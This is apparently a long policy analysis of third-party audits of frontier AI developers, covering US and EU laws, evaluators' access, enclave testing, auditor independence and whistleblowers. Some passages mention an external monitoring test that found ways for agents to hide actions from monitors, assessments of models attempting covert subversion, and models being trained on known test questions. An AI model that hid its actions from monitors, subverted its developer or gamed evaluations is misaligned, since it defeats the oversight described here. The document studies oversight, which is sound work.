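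Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits every year from 2028. California enacted two laws in September 2026. One creates a public register of AI auditors (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under the other, the state will designate "independent verification organizations", or IVOs (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a compliance audit and, for the biggest developers, a separate assessment by a licensed IVO.

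The last two documents, both voluntary, are the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, and AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators.

| Rule | Who must be competent | Who checks | Legal right to evidence | What the auditor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Each expert | The Commission | Yes, held by the Commission | Compliance and systemic risk |
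| EU Code of Practice | The evaluator | The developer | No, only a promise of adequate access | Systemic risk |
| DSA, Article 37 | The firm, or several firms jointly | The platform | Yes | Compliance, including whether safeguards work |
| Illinois SB 315 | The firm | No public body in advance | Yes, to materials | Compliance |
| California AB 1405 | The team | The auditor; the state after a complaint | No | Compliance |
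| California SB 813 | The firm | A state agency | No | Risk |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | The firm | No public body in advance | Yes | Compliance with the developer's own policy |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The firm and its staff | The Commerce Department | Yes | Whether the policy and safeguards are adequate |
| White House Accord | No known test | Nobody | No | Left to the company and auditor |
| AEF-1 | No formal qualification | Nobody | No, left to contract | Depends on the evaluation |

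### Whose expertise counts

The AI Act sets expertise requirements for individuals. The scientific panel can have up to 60 members, and each must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Any other expert the Commission appoints under Article 92 must meet the same criteria. A public body therefore checks each person's expertise before they see a model. But the criteria are poorly suited to a team with mixed expertise, because a strict reading would exclude a virologist who knew which steps in making a weapon are hard but had never worked on AI.

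The Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk at issue, as well as skill and experience in testing models. The developer decides who qualifies, and may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. While qualified people are scarce, a demanding competence rule can therefore result in no outside test. A test by a moderately skilled evaluator who was frank about its limits might have been more useful than none.

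Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the audit firm needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence and capabilities. Several firms can meet this requirement jointly, and the platform has to verify that they do. Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits, which were published in late 2024, so in practice general auditors can meet the requirement.

Illinois also applies its requirement to the firm, but less directly. The engrossed bill, a version from before enactment, requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the enacted law in almost the same words. Skadden shortens the clause to competence "including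 technical expertise", which would be a stricter rule. An accounting firm that once hired a safety researcher as a consultant has experience contracting with an expert, even if no expert works on the current audit.

A court might still find that this firm lacked the competence to do the job. But under the bill, no state agency approves the auditor, and the audit report must name the people involved but need not give their qualifications. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same sentence for its compliance audit, which would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

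AB 1405 requires the auditor to make sure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for it, including any specialised expertise. This fits the divided expertise that Hardwig described in physics. But the auditor itself judges whether its team meets the requirement, which is a weakness. To register, the auditor sends the state its certifications, its standard procedure and a description of its services of at most 500 words. The state publishes these with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but a bad audit may already have done harm by then.

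California law treats licensed accountants differently. It deems them to meet its standards of independence and competence if they follow their own profession's rules, which also require competence. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. The board would then need some way to recognise a poor AI audit, which it was not set up to do.

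The register is limited to audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon would probably not have to register.

Under SB 813, by contrast, a state agency examines the auditor first. The agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by 2028, and must consider whether an applicant engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". It will decide what is sufficient, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

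The FRONTIER Act has the most thorough check on auditors. An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its methods and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates, could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. An IVO could hire specialists but would stay fully responsible for the assessment, much as a financial auditor does under ISA 620.

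Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on licences. In choosing the panels, the Under Secretary would be like Goldman's novice, who must judge experts without sharing their expertise. Still, one official with a staff and a budget could judge them more carefully than each investor or citizen who wants to rely on an audit could.

### What the auditor can demand

The Commission has the strongest right to evidence. It can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The experts work on the Commission's behalf, and members of the scientific panel who want information for their own work must ask the Commission to request it. The Commission can use Article 92 when a provider's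 documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the panel, but the article does not create a regular audit.

The DSA gives audit firms the right to get all relevant data from a platform, enter its premises and have their questions answered.

In Illinois, the auditor can demand all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes the same right in the enacted law. The FRONTIER Act also entitles the auditor to records, personnel and systems, which the developer must provide in good time. A developer that refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

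METR based its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey on the questionnaire and some correspondence, which an auditor in Illinois could probably demand. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack also interviewed nine of OpenAI's researchers and ran AI agents on the company's data. An auditor in Illinois might have to negotiate for the interviews and for permission to run the agents.

Neither text specifically mentions a model's activations or its chain of thought. An auditor who wants them has to argue that they are reasonably necessary, and winning that argument takes skill. Suppose a developer hands over the scores of a hacking test and regards the transcripts as unnecessary. An engineer can reply that a broken network connection and an incapable model produce the same score, so the transcripts are needed to tell which occurred. A lay auditor may not know that transcripts exist.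 A skilled auditor can therefore obtain more evidence under the same legal right.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question the audit has to answer. An auditor checking whether a committee approved a release seldom needs the model's activations, but one judging whether the model is dangerous might. A narrow audit therefore gives the developer a reason to refuse deeper access.

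California's two laws give auditors no right to evidence. An auditor gets whatever the contract with the developer provides, but under AB 1405 the report has to describe "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". A regulator who learned from the report that the auditor had seen no transcripts would know to ask for them. The law deems accountants' reports sufficient if they address the required subject matter and follow professional standards, but does not specify whether accountants must list every gap in access. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report any material limit on their access, with no exception for accountants.

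Under voluntary commitments, an auditor's access depends on the company's agreement. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency, but an evaluator who does not get them can only decline the work or disclose the shortfall. The White House Accord pledge quoted by NPR mentions independence but not competence, and no auditor could use the Accord to force a company to open its files. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice promise evaluators adequate access, information and time. An evaluator cannot sue if a company breaks that promise, but the Commission can consider the breach when it checks whether the company complies with the AI Act.

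Anthropic has proposed turning some of these arrangements into law. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the company's plan. Evaluators would receive the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and could expect reasonable answers to relevant questions. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with any of the report's main claims. METR already works much like this by agreement with Anthropic, and the plan would require other developers to accept the same arrangement.

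### Following a policy and having a good one

A developer can follow its safety policy fully and still release a dangerous model, because the policy may be too weak. Illinois requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the developers set these thresholds themselves.

In the bank example, the governance auditor was checking compliance when they found that the committee had followed its 10 per cent rule. An auditor who had to judge adequacy would also ask whether 10 per cent is low enough and whether anyone had checked how hard the testers tried.

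Compliance audits can also reward vague promises. An auditor will struggle to show that a company broke a commitment to "appropriate" testing, but can check whether it kept a commitment to make 50 attempts at each task with a full set of tools. If only companies that make specific commitments get bad reports, others will learn to keep theirs vague.

The Illinois audit covers compliance with a whole section of the law, which in the engrossed bill also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer writes that its model poses little risk, the auditor may therefore have to consider whether this is true, which takes technical knowledge. But the ban exempts statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is narrower and covers only whether the developer followed its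 own framework.

The separate IVO assessment would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. At least every six months, an IVO would report on whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

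That balance is partly a value judgement, like the threshold in the bank example. The Under Secretary's regulations could settle some of it by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Otherwise, a private firm paid by the developer will decide how much risk the public should bear.

Whether an auditor can check compliance without judging adequacy depends on what the law requires. The DSA requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against systemic risks, so an auditor cannot confirm compliance without judging whether the measures are good enough. At the other extreme, an employer can comply with New York's Local Law 144 by publishing its audit result, even if the result is bad.

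The June 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have created a commission to write one standard for minimum legal compliance and another for "advanced safety". IVOs would have judged systems against the advanced safety standard, so the Assembly committee called them "effectively super-auditors" in its analysis. The final law contains neither standard. It defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing risks and in identifying the metrics for doing so. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to have this freedom to choose their own measures. But unless the state's criteria set a common standard, favourable conclusions from two IVOs could mean quite different things.

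*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments. The law does not require any developer to use the framework.

### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would put the idea of private verifiers into practice nationally. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It was still a proposal on 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported that OpenAI supports it. If it does not pass before this Congress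 ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The non-profit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, is a leading advocate of IVOs. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that they could "insulate the facts" about AI from political decisions. Under Fathom's plan, the government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license IVOs to certify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would gain partial protection from some lawsuits. An IVO that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence.

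This division of labour is attractive because elected governments would decide how much safety to require without needing enough engineers to test every model themselves. IVOs would also compete to develop better tests, and could change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that competition would favor IVOs that do no more than the government's minimum over more thorough ones, because developers want approval to be quick and cheap. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty came years later and was never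 large enough to threaten them.

A competence rule does not solve this problem. In Scholl's example, the bank leaves because the analyst sees that the rating is too high. An expert auditor who recognises weak elicitation is of little use to the public if the developer can switch to an equally qualified auditor who accepts it.

Shopping around for an auditor can get a dangerous model cleared even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that competent auditors each have a 10 per cent chance of clearing such a model by mistake, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that can consult three and keep the most favourable opinion has a 27 per cent chance of getting the model cleared (1 − 0.9³). With five auditors, the chance is 41 per cent. If the auditors all use the same method and make the same mistakes, consulting more of them does not help the developer, but a second opinion does not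 protect the public either.

The objection also applies to auditors that are not licensed IVOs. Illinois bans financial ties between developer and auditor, and fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses whom to hire next year, and an unlicensed auditor there does not face even the risk of losing a licence.

One remedy is to assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to drive better testing. It would end competition for clients, but IVOs could still compete for licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, whoever its clients were.

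*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated measurements to check their work. Auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less, though the experiment changed only the auditors' incentives and not their qualifications. Repeat checks would be harder in AI, because a model's capabilities are harder to measure a second time than smoke from a chimney.

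The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this remedy. The biggest developers could not opt out of assessment, and an IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavourable one. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce the findings. An IVO would risk its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, which would give it a reason to report faults. However, the developer would still choose and pay the IVO, and could later switch to a more lenient one.

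The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries that they caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes one of the main penalties for carelessness, so more depends on the regulator noticing it.

Scholl also doubts that IVOs can keep facts out of politics, noting that vaccines are politically contested even though they are safe. The FRONTIER Act gives another reason for doubt, because an IVO that weighs a model's benefits against the risk of mass death is making a political choice.

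According to Broadband Breakfast, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns of capture, in which an industry gains influence over those who oversee it, and of "regulatory moats", rules that keep competitors out. Competence rules could contribute to both. Many people with experience in frontier safety have worked for the large developers or depend on them for access, so a strict test would favour auditors with ties to the industry. A new firm might fail the Illinois test only because it had never employed anyone with that experience, although it could try to meet the test by hiring such people as contractors.

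Scholl fears too much competition among auditors, and strict licensing would reduce it. But if only three firms could get a licence, a regulator might hesitate to revoke one. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, report every year on barriers to entry and on IVOs' independence from the industry. The office could only recommend changes.

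Miranda Bogen, a co-author of the CDT paper, adds that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act have the same focus, and both define catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that unfairly rejected thousands of loan applicants would not meet either definition, and an auditor could pass either law's competence test without knowing how to detect discrimination.

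## How access terms protect developers, users, auditors and the public

Even where the law gives auditors a right to evidence, a contract usually specifies which files and people they can reach, how long the work lasts and what they may say afterwards. A term that protects one party often disadvantages another. For example, if auditors may read logs only at the company's offices, the logs are less likely to leak, but the auditors have less time with them and the public may get a less detailed report.

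### The agreements of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Six days later, Anthropic announced that it would host staff from Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", letting them watch models in training, follow decisions about release and speak directly to staff. Anthropic adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

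OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests) and Goodfire (which has built a platform for analysing models' internals). OpenAI had already given outsiders access twice that summer. One group investigated the Hugging Face attack, and two researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents from 21 July to 11 August.

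The blogger thezvi quotes the November terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The Straits Times gives the terms of the monitoring test in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through its training.

| Work | What the assessors can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
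| Accenture at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can | Not yet settled |
| Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts that OpenAI supplied, during six days on site | A detailed report that OpenAI could redact |
| Monitoring test, three weeks | Internal code and documents | A broad summary that OpenAI could redact |
| Apollo Research, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
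| METR's alignment assessment | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Reports to come |
| Transluce, six weeks | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI offers the four organisations "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms offer far less than Altman promised, because the projects are short and the assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a task Anthropic lists for its embedded evaluators.

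METR had asked for more. On 28 July, the day before the first visit about the Hugging Face attack, it published a proposal on how outsiders could investigate such incidents, covering the questions to answer, the access they might require and how investigators should share their findings. A second proposal, in October, described a broad survey of a developer's models for signs of misalignment. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have the same access as an employee who studies similar questions, including access to training code.

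Under the November agreement, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. If METR found no problems, that would be little evidence about models from other runs, or about how employees use the model afterwards. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

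### Protecting the developer's secrets

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven risks of giving evaluators access to frontier AI models. Somebody might steal the model, learn enough about it to rebuild its abilities, tamper with it, find a way past its safeguards, or steal an evaluator's password. Evaluators might also expose secrets by accident or keep their access after the work ends. The list comes from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and Google supported the project. The paper's ratings of each risk's severity are based on these experts' judgements, so they don't show how often such incidents happen.

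Attackers do target evaluators, though. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its publicly accessible systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. AI companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival.

For the monitoring test at OpenAI, both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's computers, which "never left the premises". This makes theft harder, but a company can usually see what happens on its own computers, so it may learn what an assessor suspects before the assessor has finished looking. An agreement could bar the company from watching the assessors' work, or let only its security staff see the records.

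If the evaluator has other clients in the industry, the contract can also require a clean team, an arrangement that companies use in merger talks. Only named people see the confidential material. They may not advise competitors for a set period, and they may share only conclusions that a lawyer has cleared with their colleagues. Accenture is an obvious candidate for this arrangement because it will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

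Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators get access only to what they need to know and use for the task, and only for a fixed time. These limits suit a planned test better than an investigation, because investigators cannot list at the start everything they will need. A fixed list of files would have kept the Hugging Face reviewers from the records they received on their third visit. A list that the auditor can extend within a day or two, with written reasons for any refusal, would protect secrets nearly as well as a fixed one.

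Companies also need some power to redact. In the monitoring test, the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with their users' full permissions. Instructions for either would help an attacker. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they reported. Once a fix is verified, there is much less reason for secrecy, so an agreement could let the auditor test the fix and set a date on which each redaction expires.

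### Testing a model inside a sealed computer

An enclave can protect some information that a contract would otherwise have to entrust to people. It is a sealed computing environment whose hardware encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot, published in August 2026, in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. Google wanted to keep the model's weights secret, and AVERI needed to keep its test questions secret because a company that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them.

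A test of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will load the model, put the questions to it and encrypt the answers. Both inspect the code.
2. The enclave loads the program. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the program, and signs it with a built-in key. Engineers call this attestation.
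3. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one for the code it approved. If they match, the developer releases the weights to the enclave and the auditor releases the questions, both in encrypted form.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions and runs the test, while neither side can look inside.
5. Only the agreed results leave the enclave. If the answers are among them, they leave in a form that only the auditor can decrypt.
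6. The auditor grades the answers and reports as much as the contract allows.

In the pilot, AVERI used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests, and nobody else could decrypt or grade the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The pilot showed that an auditor and a developer can test a model without giving each other their secrets. The public did not learn whether the model was safe, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and published no safety score. This was due to the terms of the pilot, since the technology would have allowed publication.

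There are technical limits too. Attestation proves which program ran, but the developer might load a different version of the model than its customers use. To rule this out, the auditor would have to compare a fingerprint of the weights in the enclave with one from the machines that serve customers. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves. And the test had Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, answer a fixed set of questions, which is far easier to arrange than testing an agent that works for hours with a browser and a command line.

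The developer and auditor must also agree on how much data may leave the enclave. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, so its weights fill a terabyte. If the enclave releases no more than 10 megabytes, a dishonest auditor could smuggle out at most a hundred-thousandth of the weights, but that limit still leaves room for thousands of pages of transcripts. If the enclave released only a score, the auditor could not tell a harmless model from one that never reached the server it was supposed to attack.

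### Users whose words are in the logs

Logs of a model in public use contain what people told it about their health or their employers, and few of those people expected an auditor to read them. Hurel and colleagues recommend data minimisation, which means giving evaluators no more data than the task requires. If an auditor wants to know how often a model helped with something dangerous, the company can search all its logs and hand over only the count. If the auditor needs to read conversations, software can first replace the names and addresses.

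Either method can remove evidence. An auditor with only a count cannot check whether the search worked, and a privacy filter may delete the details that made a piece of medical advice dangerous. As a compromise, the auditor can draw a small random sample, read it unaltered on site and take away only notes without names. The counts can cover the rest, and the sample gives some idea of how accurate they are.

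OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* sets a stricter rule for outsiders who look for security holes in its systems. If they gain access to anyone else's data, they must stop testing, delete their copy and report it immediately. This is reasonable for a researcher who finds a customer's credit card number, but an auditor who deleted the log of an agent's attack because it contained a user's name would be destroying evidence. An audit contract should instead provide for sealing such a file until someone has removed the name.

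Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold the transcripts of a hacking test like ExploitGym, because they mostly record the work of AI agents. A company that cites users' privacy to withhold such transcripts should be able to identify the personal data in them.

### Protecting the auditor's independence

An auditor can't warn anyone unless its contract allows publication. OpenAI described its rules in answers to a questionnaire, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Evaluators who tested a public model independently could publish without OpenAI's approval. Results from tests before release were confidential unless OpenAI agreed to publication, and it had the final say on what went into its system cards. Readers of a system card therefore could not know whether an evaluator had wanted to include worse findings.

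OpenAI has also publicly described its confidentiality and publication terms, calling outside assessment a protection against "self-confirmation". According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information, and it compensates assessors with money or computing time regardless of what they find.

Apollo's agreement of November 2026 is clearer. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI could have valid grounds to object to an embarrassing finding. A neutral referee with a technical adviser could settle such disputes, and would have to do so within days to be useful before a release.

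The second threat to independence is money. The day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

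Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 of the firm's staff (Anthropic, 2025). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture later projected its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir would more than double in a year.

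A fee that does not depend on the findings gives little protection if the evaluator has much more business at stake. Suppose a firm earns $2 million from an evaluation and $60 million from other work that depends on the same developer. If a damning report carried a 5 per cent risk of losing the other work, the expected loss would be $3 million, more than the whole fee. The firm would then have a financial reason to avoid a damning report, even if nobody offered a bribe or made a threat.

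Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Anthropic is also in talks with METR, which would take part at its own expense. METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, a combined minimum of $400 million a year, so donations would have to grow a great deal to fund evaluation on that scale.

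According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for over $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Auditors can also face lawsuits, because breaking into a system to test it may violate computer crime law. In its vulnerability policy, OpenAI promises to treat good-faith security research that follows the policy as authorised, and not to sue over accidental violations. In return, researchers must test only the systems OpenAI has listed and keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days.

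A safe harbour of this kind helps small organisations that could not afford to defend a lawsuit. But OpenAI's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies, and because it covers security holes, a researcher who studies whether a model deceives its users might not qualify. Auditors who work under contract need a similar promise that covers their whole task and does not lapse if they publish something the company dislikes.

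### What the public can find out about withheld evidence

A report with gaps is much more useful if readers can see where the gaps are. OpenAI could redact METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, but METR could include a statement summarising the redactions. The terms of the monitoring test were worse for the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

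Apollo's terms are better on this point because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A separate rule covers what its assessors hear from employees. If an engineer mentions that OpenAI cut a test short, for example, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but not that a test had been cut short.

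Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. A principal may want to go further and treat a company's refusal to give access as a sign that its records are damaging. The strength of that sign depends on how often companies with harmless records also refuse. Suppose one company in five has damaging records, and these companies refuse access 80 per cent of the time, while the others refuse 30 per cent of the time to protect trade secrets. The probability that a refusing company has damaging records is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40 per cent.

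The refusal doubles the public's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent but proves nothing. If companies with harmless records knew that refusals would count against them, they would refuse less often. If they refused only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67 per cent. An agreement that lets the auditor publish every refusal therefore makes later refusals more informative. If the company can refuse in secret, the public's estimate stays at 20 per cent.

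The public also needs the auditor to choose which logs to read, because a company that picked the sample could leave out every run that contained misconduct. The company can first hand over a numbered list of all its test runs, with a digital fingerprint of each transcript. The auditor then picks numbers at random, and the company supplies those transcripts. If someone has edited a transcript since its fingerprint was taken, the two will not match. The auditor still has to check that the list is complete, as the Hugging Face reviewers did by tracing messages back to transcripts.

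Random samples are poor at finding rare events. One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", where subversion means covertly working against the developer's intentions. If Apollo read transcripts of 3,000 random sessions and found no attempts, it could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 sessions included one. A million sessions could still include up to about 1,000 attempts. Apollo will therefore have to rely partly on OpenAI's monitors, which it can examine. The monitoring test is a reason to examine them closely, even though OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws.

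### Employees who talk to auditors

Employees can point an auditor to records that sampling would miss, but they risk their jobs by doing so. NBC DFW's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risk'* quotes a June 2024 letter in which current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried these employees did not involve illegal acts. They asked the companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and others, and for a promise not to retaliate against people who went public after internal channels had failed.

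Outside inquiries do not always let employees speak confidentially. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the 2024 investigation into Altman's conduct gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

Mother Jones reports that under the November 2026 terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays an NPR story, adds that assessors must involve management before a substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation. But an employee who wanted to report a manager would probably not welcome a rule that management must hear of the meeting first. A confidential phone line or mailbox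 run by the auditor would avoid this problem, even if OpenAI still selected the employees for ordinary technical interviews.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the rules can be for employees. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni says he also helped investigate the attack.

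Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

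OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ reports that the company told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had each broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also says its investigation confirmed the mishandling, according to a statement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. After their dismissal, the three sent a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said in an internal memo that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

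Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The employees have an interest in clearing their names, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that it does not punish critics. The company may also have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in somebody less outspoken.

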